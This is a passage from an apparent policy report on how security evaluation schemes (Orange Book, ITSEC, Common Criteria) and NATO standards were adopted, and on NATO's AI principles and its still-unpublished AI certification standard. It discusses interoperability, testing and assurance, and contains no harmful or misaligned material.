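
Class C products let users decide who else could open their files. Class B products added labels that no user could override, so someone with a secret clearance could not open a top-secret file even if its owner wanted to share it. A1 required the same features as B3, but the maker also had to specify and verify the design using formal mathematical methods.

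Each rating combined what a product could do with how much confidence the evaluators had in it. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) illustrates the difference with two painted picnic tables that look identical, although only one is made of treated wood. Evaluators could not examine every part of a computer system, so they relied heavily on indirect evidence, such as design documents and the maker's development practices. The council pointed out that if two firms made identical products and only one kept thorough documents, the other firm's product would get a lower rating despite being equally secure.

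### One product's evaluation

By 1991, according to the National Research Council, the centre's procedure had five phases. The vendor proposed a target rating, and evaluators commented during development. They then analysed the design and tested the finished product, including by trying to break into it. The last phase covered later versions of C2 and B1 products, so that a vendor could improve them without starting the evaluation again.

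IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on IBM mainframes, was among the first products to receive a rating. In May 1982 Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, had named it as an example of a product for class C2. IBM could reasonably expect that result, but RACF received C1 when the evaluation finished in 1984.

The reason is not in the public record, but according to Lipner, discussion at the time centred on a control called object reuse. When a user deletes a file, its contents can remain on the disk. If the system gives that space to another user's new file without clearing it, that user may be able to read the deleted contents. IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the computer too much. A competing product, ACF2, included the control and received C2 at about the same time. A buyer who saw only the two ratings would have known which product did better,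 but not that the difference was probably in how they handled deleted files.

Lipner thinks IBM should have seen this problem coming, because the requirement was in the text. Other disputes were harder to foresee. Vendors and evaluators argued over whether channels between running programs counted as "named objects", and whether security controls should apply to operators who already had physical access to the machine. The online forum they used accumulated more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. An entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

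Evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation for them. They argued that they could not understand the systems without these documents. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers.

### Europe's criteria and mutual recognition

The American centre did not evaluate products from foreign vendors, which encouraged other countries to write their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined theirs into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) of 1991. ITSEC assessed a product's security features separately from confidence in them. The vendor wrote a "security target" listing the protections it claimed for the product, and evaluators assigned a level from E0 to E6 according to the strength of the evidence.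 A firewall maker no longer had to add features meant for a military mainframe to get a good rating.

Vendors now had to satisfy two systems. Smith's *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* records that Microsoft had Windows NT 3 evaluated under the Orange Book in 1995 and under ITSEC in 1996. To avoid this repetition, the four European governments, Canada and the United States jointly wrote the Common Criteria. The first version appeared in 1994, and ISO published a later version as an international standard in 1999.

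The Common Criteria kept the security target and added the protection profile, which sets requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. A government can write or choose a profile for firewalls and ask every bidder to meet it. The scheme also has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7. A higher level means evaluators examined more evidence, not that the product has more protections, so a product with a high level and few security claims may protect very little.

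The table lists Smith's rough equivalents between the systems, though Smith warns that experts disagree about them. It also lists the evidence that each ITSEC level added, as the National Research Council summarized it in 1991. The last column totals Lipner's yearly figures, which include repeat evaluations of some products.

| Orange Book class | ITSEC level | Evidence added at the ITSEC level | Common Criteria level | Orange Book evaluations, 1984–1998 |
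|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | E1 | Testing | EAL 2 | 1 |
| C2 | E2 | Control of versions and distribution | EAL 3 | 32 |
| B1 | E3 | Access to detailed design and source code | EAL 4 | 28 |
| B2 | E4 | Rigorous analysis of vulnerabilities | EAL 5 | 6 |
| B3 | E5 | Demonstrated match between design and source code | EAL 6 | 5 |
| A1 | E6 | Formal models and descriptions | EAL 7 | 4 |

In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept many of one another's Common Criteria evaluations. A wider arrangement followed in May 2000. By 2012 it had 26 members, of which 16 issued certificates and ten only accepted them.

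Trust in foreign evaluations was limited from the start. In 1991 staff at the American evaluation centre told the National Research Council that they might accept foreign ratings up to about B1 but not above. They were reluctant to rely on outsiders for systems that separated different levels of military secrets. In 2014 the members of the arrangement lowered the limit, and they now recognise one another's certificates only up to EAL 2, or up to EAL 4 if the evaluation follows a protection profile they developed together. Countries had found it easier to trust a foreign laboratory when both sides had agreed in advance what it would test.

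The Common Criteria are still used in this narrower form. The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme, which has applied since February 2025, is based on them.

### What evaluation cost

Smith counted 242 product evaluations between 1984 and 1999 in the official American, British and Australian lists. They averaged three a year in the 1980s, just over ten from 1990 to 1993, and 30 a year from 1994. Most of the growth came from ITSEC, which used commercial laboratories, while the American centre at first did every evaluation itself, with limited staff.

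One vendor informally estimated that a B1 evaluation cost $2.5 million in the mid-1990s. The usual estimate for a roughly comparable ITSEC or Common Criteria evaluation was $1 million. Since 1987, an average of 38 per cent of each year's evaluations had been repeats, because a vendor had released a new version or another country wanted its own criteria applied. Digital Equipment Corporation took three versions of one operating system through evaluation between 1994 and 1996.

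The National Research Council found that the American process was also very time-consuming, and it delayed the delivery of evaluated systems because evaluators had to examine a finished product. In a fast-moving market, a buyer who insisted on a rating could end up with an older product than one who did not.

### Why Lipner thinks the Orange Book failed

The Orange Book expected vendors to get a C2 rating quickly and then work their way up, but few did. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had a rating of B2 or above. Digital cancelled a high-security evaluation that year because too few customers wanted the product. IBM built a B2 version of one system and then gave it to a consulting company.

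Lipner traces this failure to a mistaken view of the market. Government customers were too few to change how large companies built their products, and commercial customers did not want labels that users could not override. Many military users had little reason to want them either. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system built on the underlying security model and found it almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting some programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the guarantee the model was supposed to provide.

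The government then lowered its ambitions. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most large vendors complied, and the features C2 required are common today. Lipner counts this as the best case for the Orange Book, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. He thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good overall, mainly because researchers and companies spent so much effort on controls and documents that nobody used. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before its publication and later ran secure development at Microsoft, which had its products evaluated.

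Lipner's most damaging point is that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others", as people who hunted for flaws in commercial software showed in the late 1990s. He gives no figures for this, but the governments that ran the scheme reached a similar view. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents had brought no benefit. In early 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited itself to tightly specified tests of particular features. The officials' verdict is more persuasive because they had good reason to defend a system they had run for 30 years. It applies mainly to products with middling ratings, since only 15 of the 76 Orange Book evaluations in Lipner's figures were at B2 or above.

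### Who did the decisive work

The United States wrote the original quality assurance standard, and NATO brought it to Europe. Britain's Defence Standards were identical to NATO's AQAPs, and the exchange of audits gave other defence ministries a practical reason to use the same wording. Without NATO, Britain might have copied the American specification directly or written its own. The British Standards Institution then turned the defence requirement into a commercial one, and ISO made it international. NATO can fairly be credited with the intermediate step, but not with the worldwide spread of ISO 9000, which owed more to customers in the European market.

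NATO played no comparable part in the history of computer security. The United States wrote the first criteria alone, European governments wrote more flexible ones, and a group of governments merged the two sets. ISO then published the text those governments had written. All five countries in the 1998 agreement belonged to NATO, but they acted on their own behalf. Australia and New Zealand soon joined them, and by 2012 the members included Japan, India and Pakistan.

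Purchasing rules influenced vendors more than who had written the standard. According to Smith, the British government required evaluated security products and enforced the requirement, while the American government did not enforce its own. Lipner judges the American policy less harshly, noting that agencies could hardly buy a commercial operating system without a C2 rating. Still, British enforcement affected where companies had their products evaluated. From 1996, fewer than a quarter of evaluations took place in the United States, although American companies arguably dominated the market and their government had invented the method.

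Both standards meet two of the three tests for a de facto rule. They spread without a general legal duty, and a supplier that refused either could lose sales. The evidence for the third test, that they changed how developers tested their products, is weaker. Vendors added some security features and a great deal of documentation. But IBM accepted a lower rating for RACF rather than add a control that its engineers disliked, and the managers in Beckerdite's survey spoke more about access to markets than about defects.

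### Systems that change with every update

A security rating belongs to one version of a product in one configuration. This was already a problem in 1991, when none of the computers that the American centre had rated included network software in the evaluated version, although many customers were going to connect them to a network. The National Research Council warned that adding the software to some of these computers would formally void the rating and introduce security-critical code that nobody had evaluated.

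Frequent retraining makes this worse for AI systems. Even if repeat evaluations cost much less than the first, a developer might release a new version before evaluators had finished evaluating the old one.

A process certificate avoids the problem because the auditor examines how a firm trains, tests and releases its software, and those procedures can stay the same from one version to the next. That helps explain the appeal of ISO/IEC 42001, a civilian management standard for AI, and NATO's planned AI certificate, both of which are process standards. But such a certificate is little evidence of how well the version a soldier is using today works. An auditor who only confirmed that a retraining procedure existed would have missed the update that made the TNO vehicle detector worse on low-altitude flights. To catch that fault, the procedure would have to require the low-altitude test after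 every update and state what result should stop the release.

The National Research Council proposed handling change differently, with independent reviewers examining a product's design before release and customers reporting faults and incidents afterwards. A new version would receive another design review if it changed what the product did, but not if it only fixed bugs. The committee accepted that early customers would have less protection, which is harder to accept for AI in a weapon than for an office computer. It is also hard to distinguish a bug fix from a new function in a system that learns from data. The harmful TNO update changed only the training images, so it could have passed for a minor fix.

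## Which agreed NATO standards members put into practice, 2001 to 2026

ISO 9000 and the Common Criteria spread largely because buyers asked for them, but many NATO standards lack that pressure. A country ratifies a standard and then decides when to apply it. There are few public figures on how often countries apply the standards they ratify.

### What the public figures cover

In November 2020 the NATO Standardization Office's *List of Current NATO Standards* contained 1,149 items, including 1,054 cover documents. A cover document is the administrative part of a STANAG or a STANREC, a NATO recommendation that is weaker than a STANAG. The list includes both types and omits documents too sensitive for a public website, so it gives only a rough idea of how many STANAGs exist.

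NATO stores each country's ratification answers in a database, but published figures on implementation are scattered. The most useful are in NATO (2020), a set of slides for the allies' military representatives that covers eleven joint doctrine publications issued between 2008 and 2018. The alliance had about 30 members at the time, and between 5 and 14 of them had reported implementing each publication, with a median of 9. The oldest publication, on deploying forces, had the most reports, and one on oceanography, which a landlocked country may not need, had the fewest.

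These figures count what countries reported to NATO, so the true rate of use could be higher or lower. A country may follow a doctrine without telling NATO, or report a change that never reached its units. Some charts in the slides also group allies that had not replied with allies that had promised to implement a standard but given no date. Depending on the subject, between 4 and 11 allies had missed more than half of the 2018 meetings of the board responsible for the standards.

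Countries can have honest reasons for ratifying a standard they are not ready to apply. In *Monitoring STANAG Implementation*, Myriounis (2018) describes how the Greek general staff first asks whether a standard concerns a capability Greece has and meets a confirmed need. It then considers the effects on training, budgets, laws and intellectual property. If Greece wants the standard but cannot yet schedule the work, it ratifies and leaves the implementation date open. Myriounis estimates that interoperability can take up to 40 per cent of the budget for buying and maintaining military systems, so an open date may simply reflect a lack of money.

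### The network in Afghanistan

The international force in Afghanistan, which NATO led from 2003, began with about 5,000 troops around Kabul and had well over 100,000 from 48 countries by 2010. RAND's *Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network* (2014), a study for the US Army, found that the troops had been working on four main computer networks. Two were American, one belonged to the international force and one to NATO.

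Staff had to send files between networks through a "guard", a system that checks what may cross a security boundary. Guards worked when data had a fixed format, but they could not properly filter Word and PDF files, which held much of what officers needed to share. At a conference in Qatar in 2008, participants proposed removing the boundary by putting everyone in the Afghan mission on one network at one level of secrecy. General David McKiernan, who commanded the force, approved the idea in early 2009. His successor, General Stanley McChrystal, ordered all the countries in the mission to share information on the new Afghan Mission Network, and by 2011 all 48 were using it.

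NATO provided the core and each country connected its own network to it. A country therefore kept control of its equipment but had to make it work with everyone else's. This took a year to 18 months on average, according to *Streamlining Coalition Mission Network Participation* (2013), published by AFCEA, an American military communications association.

Joining instructions tell a country what its network must do before it can connect. In June 2013 officials tried to shorten the process by writing reusable templates based on the Afghan instructions. Lieutenant Colonel Jenniffer Romero of the US Air Force, who led the work, said nobody had formally assessed and documented the Afghan network's minimum requirements. Her team built a test network with voice, chat, email and document handling. Eight other countries and two NATO bodies helped write and test the templates. No country volunteered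 to write the cybersecurity part. Romero's team gave a two-page outline to the US National Security Agency, which returned guidance that any country could follow.

The instructions were backed by tests. An international group called Coalition Interoperability Assurance and Validation reviewed every technology upgrade before anyone installed it in Afghanistan. Working in laboratories outside the country, it tested complete tasks, known as "mission threads", which is closer to real use than checking each program separately. A test of medical evacuation, for example, might check whether a request typed into a Danish system reached an American helicopter crew with the location intact.

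RAND says the network gave the allies a better shared picture of events. It drew on documents, site visits and interviews, but many of the interviews were with people who had built or run the network, so its praise should be discounted somewhat. The fact that 48 countries connected to the network is stronger evidence.

NATO turned the Afghan arrangement into a permanent programme, Federated Mission Networking, in 2015. According to an encyclopedia article, *Federated Mission Networking*, the programme has 40 members: the 32 allies, seven other countries and NATO's command structure. They agree on technical specifications, issued in numbered editions called spirals, and on instructions for joining, staying in and leaving a network. A factsheet from NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) describes members as equals that keep their autonomy but commit to common standards. Under the rules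 in NATO's *What is FMN?*, a member country's forces take part in regular testing and training, and may join an operation's network only once they reach the required level of compliance.

NATO has trouble keeping up with its own specifications. In October 2025 the NCI Agency's *DCIS FMN Spiral-4 and Spiral 5 Compliancy* (2025) asked industry for help in upgrading deployable NATO systems that were still below Spiral 5. The agency, which runs NATO's communications, treated non-compliance as a shortfall that made it harder to command forces. It asked suppliers, among other things, whether their products could handle data packets of a given size and supported particular encryption methods. Engineers can answer such questions with a yes or a no, but a vehicle detector could meet every requirement of this kind and still fail to detect a truck in fog.

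### Why a 155 mm shell may not suit a 155 mm gun

Modern Western artillery mostly fires shells 155 millimetres in diameter, but a matching diameter only means that the shell should fit the gun. A complete round has four parts: a shell, a fuze that sets it off, a propellant charge and a primer that ignites the charge. Allies can buy each part from a different maker. European Security & Defence's *The NATO Ammunition Interchangeability Challenge in the Land Domain* (2026), by the former NATO armaments adviser Osman Tasman, explains that the combination must also survive firing, land where the gunner aims with the expected effect, and be safe to store and move. NATO's standards for some munitions cover only whether they fit.

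Parts that each meet their standard can still be unsafe together. The American M107 artillery shell dates from 1958, and some modern charges are too powerful for it. Major Eric Johnson, an American artillery officer who advised Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, reports in the Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo* that Ukrainian units have recorded damaged guns and crew deaths after firing unsafe combinations.

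Accuracy depends on a firing table, which shows the crew how to aim a particular gun with a particular shell and charge at a given distance. Shells of different weights fly differently, so a crew with the wrong table may have to fire several rounds to find the target, which gives the enemy time to move.

Each country tests the combinations it buys and may report the results to NATO, which compiles them in a document called AOP-29. NATO staff looked at just five of the main artillery producers and found more than 60,000 theoretical combinations. That is too many to test, so it matters a great deal whether allies share their results. AOP-29 had no data on systems fielded after the mid-1990s, although NATO expected to release a digital replacement by the end of 2025. Even when an ally has reported a good result, other countries often repeat the test because their own rules require national certification.

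Companies have commercial reasons to keep ammunition from being interchangeable. They often own the technical data, and their maintenance contracts may allow only certain brands of ammunition. In October 2023 Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, told Reuters that a firm whose shell fits only its own gun can "force the users to buy your ammunition", according to the Kyiv Independent's *NATO official*. He had also said that 14 members had reserved the right to deviate from the common standard. The number of reservations doesn't show how many models of shell those members make, although Militarnyi's *NATO urges common standards for artillery ammunition* interpreted it as 14 types of shell. Johnson counted nearly 50 models of high-explosive shell in Ukrainian use, from inside and outside NATO, and 17 types of howitzer to fire them.

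No army had ever mixed NATO's artillery on the scale that Ukraine's did. Soon after the first deliveries, Ukrainian gunners were sending NATO photographs of parts and asking whether they could fire them together. NATO could answer only if some country had tested that combination and reported it, or if experts could make a reasonable guess. In one case, an American fuze-programming device could not set another ally's fuze, even though both met the relevant STANAG. The device's software did not have that fuze on its list, and only an update from the manufacturer could fix this.

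Ukraine's forces then compiled their own chart of safe combinations. Their Kropyva software can also estimate a firing table from two or three test shots at maximum range, but the estimate is reliable only in conditions like those of the test, such as the same wind and barrel wear. The United States also sent firing tables with the shells it donated. *Future Artillery 2024* (Fiorenza, 2024) reports that conference participants described Ukraine as the most interoperable country in Europe, because it could fire American shells that European allies could not. This was a remark and not a measurement, but it suggests that having the data mattered more than having ratified the standard.

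### What Link 16 leaves out

Link 16 is a secure radio network over which NATO aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries exchange information. *NATO's digital arsenal* (2026), from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), explains that the network shares tracks but not plots. Plots are the echoes a radar first receives. The radar's computer works out which plots come from one object and turns them into a track, such as an aircraft's position and course.

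Each system processed its own radar data and sent its allies a short result, which suited the computers of the 1990s because raw data from every radar would have overwhelmed them. But a computer discards echoes it cannot confidently identify. A frigate and a Patriot battery might each pick up faint echoes from the same low-flying missile without having enough to form a track. Neither would report anything, although their combined echoes might have revealed the missile. Newer command systems such as Ukraine's Delta can gather the raw data and look for such patterns.

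An ally that receives a radar track also has to trust the sender's processing, because it cannot check the original echoes. Armed forces have had decades to learn how far to trust radar processing. AI-generated intelligence poses the same problem, and they have much less experience with it.

### Lynch's warning about AI intelligence

In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and a senior NATO intelligence official, described a commander who receives contradictory reports from two allies, each using its own AI model trained on its own images and labels. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, and with what confidence. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), he said NATO needed agreed standards for how countries train and document their models, how they mark reports that AI helped produce,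 and how much confidence each use requires.

Suppose Lynch's commander receives two reports in a common file format. A Polish model reports with 90 per cent confidence that a bridge is standing, and a Spanish model reports with 90 per cent confidence that it has collapsed. The format would let the commander read both reports, but choosing between them would require knowing how often each model had been right at that confidence level on similar images. The two countries could supply that information only if they had tested their models in comparable ways.

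Lynch's example was hypothetical, and as an intelligence policy chief he had reason to stress policy. But others in NATO see the broader gap too. In NTSA's *NATO Needs to Speak One Data Language* (2025), Colonel George Cushman, an analyst at a NATO command, called for common data across training, wargaming and command systems. Lynch thought the next three years would decide whether standards arrived before the technology outran them. That is a short time for NATO, which took about a decade to revise its first quality standard.

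### Why NATO cannot measure the gap

Even if members agreed on such standards, NATO would find it hard to tell whether they had made a difference. *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025), published by the US Army War College, concludes that the alliance still cannot fully or accurately measure how well its forces work together. NATO defines four levels of interoperability, from 0 (forces cannot operate together) to 3 (forces are fully integrated), and distinguishes between technical, procedural and human interoperability. Exercises produce plenty of data, but observers record it in different ways, so analysts cannot easily compare one year or country with another. NATO's database of lessons has several hundred entries on interoperability but no structured way to extract them. Because people mostly submit problems, the entries also contain little about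 what works.

The most developed tool belongs to the US Army. Trained observers answer set questions about an exercise, and a spreadsheet turns the answers into scores. Deni and colleagues found that the tool averages answers that cannot sensibly be averaged, such as a yes or no with a rating on a four-step scale. Most of its questions concern technology, and many are scored lower when a liaison officer does the job instead of a machine. A warship that keeps radio silence could score badly for failing to connect. The US Army also controls the questions, so it could change them without asking NATO.

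The study therefore prefers a common format for recording the questions, answers and circumstances, rather than a single tool for everyone. Countries could then keep their own methods and still compare results. The same approach would suit AI test records.

### Which features went with uptake

The Afghan network had a check at the point of use, shared testing, heavy American involvement and a war, so its success alone cannot show which of these mattered. Small-arms ammunition helps separate these factors. NATO's test centres in Britain and the United States use the same test manual as approved national laboratories. A cartridge design that passes receives a NATO number and may carry a special symbol. Countries then submit a production sample every year, or when production resumes. NATO's procurement agency buys only approved designs of standard small-arms ammunition. European Security & Defence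 judges the system very successful, apart from occasional non-compliance. The system grew out of fear of a Soviet invasion, but it has kept working for decades without that threat.

Shared testing and a gate can therefore sustain a standard without a war, while war alone does less to sustain one. Allied troops had been fighting in Afghanistan for nine years before the common network began operating in 2010, because a commander made sharing a requirement. In Ukraine, urgent need led to useful improvisations within NATO's existing standards, but nearly four years into the full-scale invasion the alliance was still working on mutual recognition of ammunition tests.

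A dominant supplier can help allies put a standard into practice faster, as the United States did with its firing tables, but the allies then depend on its permission. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which Ukraine at first could not use against targets inside Russia. According to ECFR, American export rules covered the mission-planning software and data, so Washington had to approve such strikes.

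Entry checks have the strongest record of securing compliance, though only with the requirements they test. Adding an AI requirement to the joining instructions for a mission network would give allies a reason to comply, but they would still have to agree on the test. NATO never built a central testing system for artillery shells like the one for cartridges because testing costs too much, open-air results are hard to repeat, and allies could not easily choose a reference gun. AI software is cheaper to retest than a howitzer, but its scores also change with the conditions, and allies would need reference images they trusted and were willing to share.

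## NATO's AI principles and its promised certification standard, 2019 to 2026

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for military AI that came largely from the United States. It later promised a certification standard to turn them into checks that a project team could carry out, but it appears to have published neither that standard nor any other common test.

### Five American principles and six NATO ones

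The Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon's outside advisers on innovation, argued in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* that AI would affect every part of the department, and proposed five principles for its use. The board had spent 15 months on the work and consulted AI experts, current and former defence leaders and the public, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. It delivered the proposal in October 2019, and the department adopted it in February 2020 for combat and non-combat uses. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), saw the principles partly as a competitive advantage. He said the nation that successfully put AI principles into practice would lead in AI for many years.

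NATO leaders named AI as one of seven priority technologies in December 2019, and defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology*. The strategy contains six Principles of Responsible Use, which NATO attributes to "Allied approaches" and work in international bodies, without naming any country. A reporter judged in Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) that they "strongly reflect" the five American principles. A comparison with the American wording in JAIC's *A Closer Look* supports that judgment.

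| Subject | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | Compliance with national and international law, "as applicable" | NATO added the principle |
| Responsibility | Department personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | NATO does not name who is responsible |
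| Understanding | "Relevant personnel" understand the technology; "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation | "Appropriately understandable and transparent" AI; verification and validation at NATO or national level | NATO dropped "auditable" and "documentation" and added official checks |
| Reliability | Testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" within defined uses | Testing of "safety, security, and robustness" within defined uses, including through NATO or national certification | NATO replaced "effectiveness" and added certification |
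| Control | Ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways | Ability to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation"; appropriate human-machine interaction | Switching off became one example among possible steps |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimize unintended bias | "Proactive steps" to minimize it, including in data sets | NATO mentioned data sets |

The reliability principle retains a small trace of its American source. Its first sentence uses NATO's usual term, "AI applications", but its second refers to "such capabilities", which fits the American text, where the subject is "AI capabilities".

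Some of the changes follow from NATO being an alliance. The Pentagon could assign responsibility to its own personnel, but NATO was writing for 30 countries, and its wording is less useful when several of them share a system. If a Spanish officer on a NATO network acts on the output of a Polish model, "clear human responsibility" does not settle whether Spain, Poland or NATO is accountable for a mistake. The words "as applicable" in the principle on law also suit countries that have not all joined the same treaties.

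The omission of "auditable" and "documentation" matters more for AI assurance, because allies need records to check one another's tests. NATO's reference to "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms" may imply such records, but the American text explicitly called for them.

### What other texts kept and changed

NATO calls its principles a baseline and acknowledges that some allies already had their own. It also says the principles do not supersede national or international commitments, so an ally with an existing list does not have to replace it.

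In August 2026, the Pentagon's self-assessment toolkit, as described by Tradewind AI, still checked projects against the department's own principles rather than NATO's, although officials had renamed it from "Responsible AI Toolkit" to "AI Assurance Toolkit".

The UK Ministry of Defence set up an ethics panel in 2021 to advise on its principles, policies and frameworks, according to its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, by Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), reviews several sets of principles, including one by a scholar named Taddeo that is associated with Britain's defence science laboratory. Like NATO's six principles, Taddeo's list includes reliability, but it adds monitoring from design through to deployment. It also makes "meaningful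 human control" a principle, a phrase absent from NATO's six, and has no separate principle on bias. The list covers support tasks and operations without physical force, such as cyber operations, and leaves combat for later papers.

Taddeo had considered the American advisers' proposal directly. Two allies' texts can therefore be similar because both drew on the same American source, even if NATO played no part.

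Suppliers also change the principles. Anneken and colleagues, who work at the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, add proportionality to their list. They also include monitoring, auditing and logging under traceability, which restores the audit requirement that NATO had left out. In these few texts, the people closest to a system rewrite the principles to suit their own work, but there are too few of them to show what the other allies did.

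### From the reliability principle to a test

Anneken and colleagues describe software that helps a submarine crew classify ships seen through the periscope. In their scenario, the software cannot classify a fishing boat as either military or civilian. A heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that influenced the result, shows that the boat's harpoon had wrongly raised the score for "military".

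Suppose a navy wants similar software for daytime video from a drone. The limits in this example are invented, and the sample sizes are calculated from them.

NATO's reliability principle first requires an "explicit, well-defined" use case. The navy writes that the software will alert an analyst and will not choose targets. The drone will fly 300 to 1,000 metres above the Baltic, and the ships will be no more than 5 kilometres away. The navy makes no claim about the software outside those limits.

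The navy then has to translate "safety, security, and robustness" into errors that a tester can count. Its main worry is that the software will classify a civilian ship as military. It requires this to happen with fewer than 1 in 100 civilian ships and wants 95 per cent confidence in the result. If the true error rate were 1 in 100, the chance of classifying *n* ships without a mistake would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 ships. The software must therefore classify 299 civilian ships without a mistake, or 473 with at most one mistake. They must be different ships, because the software would tend to get 299 pictures of the same ferry all right or all wrong.

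Software can still pass on its average error rate while doing badly on the ships that matter most, those most likely to confuse it. Suppose only four of the 473 ships carry fishing gear that resembles a weapon, and the software's single mistake is on one of them. It passes despite misjudging a quarter of these ships. The navy could add a separate requirement for them. If the software classified 59 such ships without a mistake, the navy could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such ships was below 1 in 20.

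Software that labelled every ship civilian would pass all of these tests. To exclude it, the navy also has to test the software on warships. It could ask for 95 per cent confidence that the software recognises at least 90 per cent of them, which requires a test on 29 warships without a miss. The American principle clearly requires a test of this kind because it mentions effectiveness. It is less clear whether NATO's "robustness" does, since software can behave consistently without being effective.

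The principle also requires testing and assurance across the whole life cycle. The navy might repeat the tests after every update, include ships that the developers had not seen, and block any version that failed. Another navy might settle for an annual review, accept 1 error in 20 across all civilian ships, and test the software on only 59 of them. Both could truthfully report that they had tested the software within its use case, as the principle requires, although the second had allowed five times the error rate.

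The principle sets no error limit or confidence level, and it doesn't settle who picks the test ships, who may see the results or who can refuse the system. Certification could settle some of these questions, but the principle allows "NATO and/or national" procedures, so each ally can use its own.

### The review board's mandate

In October 2022 defence ministers agreed to set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. NATO announced that the board's first task would be to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI. Each member country nominates one person to the board, who may come from government, academia, a company or civil society. The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the standard. Its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, and Finland and Sweden took part as invitees,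 according to NATO (2023).

Under the mandate NATO published, the board writes toolkits for the NATO Enterprise, meaning NATO's own commands, agencies and staff. Managers of AI projects there must periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and they and their colleagues must comply with the certification standard "once issued". Member countries may use any of this material "on a voluntary basis", and the board also collects useful information and offers it to them.

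A Polish army project would therefore need the certificate only if Poland chose to require it, but a NATO agency buying software might have to ask the supplier for the records the standard required. The supplier could find it cheaper to keep the same records for all its military customers. A rule with narrow legal reach could spread this way, as quality audits did, but that depends on NATO issuing the standard and buying enough AI for suppliers to care.

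The certificate will be a process standard. In the ship example, it might require the navy to write down the use case, set an error limit before testing and repeat the test after an update. It would probably let the project team decide whether that limit is 1 in 100 or 1 in 20. NATO said in 2023 that the standard would include quality controls and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially on governability, traceability and reliability. It would also cover projects that analyse data without using AI.

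The board must ensure that its work does not raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". This is a reasonable instruction, because a NATO board could easily create unused paperwork, as the Orange Book did. But it also favours those who want to skip a test. Flying a drone at ten metres to collect test images takes time and money, and the board has to show that the delay is necessary, whereas nobody has to show that leaving the test out is safe.

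Self-assessment adds to this weakness because project leaders usually want their projects to go ahead. A U.S. Department of Defense form, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, gives an idea of the questions involved. One is whether there is a clear line of accountability for AI-generated decisions and outputs. This may usefully prompt a manager to appoint someone, but the manager can answer "yes" without running any tests. NATO's published mandate for the board mentions no power to stop a project over a poor answer.

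### What became of the certificate

NATO said in February 2023 that the board was due to complete the standard by the end of that year. As of 6 December 2026, neither an issued standard nor NATO's self-assessment form appears to be public. NATO's timeline of its technology work, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of work on the certificate but no completion. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the timeline includes events as minor as the launch of a web portal.

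In May 2024, five months after the deadline, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024) presented the board's tasks to a public audience without mentioning a finished certificate. Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed among the main challenges that the technology was outpacing rules and standards. In July 2024, allied leaders were still calling for best practices on certification.

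NATO may have an internal version of the standard. In late October 2024 Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, said his team had developed a version of its toolkit with NATO. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reported that the team started from the American version, an interactive checklist for officials, and matched it to NATO's principles and data life cycle. Johnson said the NATO version was not publicly available. It could contain much of the same material as a certification standard, although a toolkit does not constitute certification.

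Johnson hoped that compatible procedures would eventually save allies from repeating one another's work. If another country certified a model through a process that matched the American one, he said, the Pentagon "may not have to run it through our process". That would be mutual recognition, with the American process as the model, but Johnson did not promise it.

Keeping the contents secret would limit the certificate's influence even if NATO staff were already using it, because a small company cannot design its testing around a standard it has never read. There is also no obvious security reason to hide a general process for responsible AI. NATO (2025) approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework in August 2025, so it can publish this kind of guidance.

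NATO has not publicly explained the delay. One possible cause is that AI changed during the drafting. The board first met only a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The reliability principle assumes that a system has an explicit use case, such as recognising ships, whereas the same language model may draft reports and translate intercepted messages. A standard could require a separate test for each approved task, but users would soon find unapproved ones.

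### Testing plans since 2024

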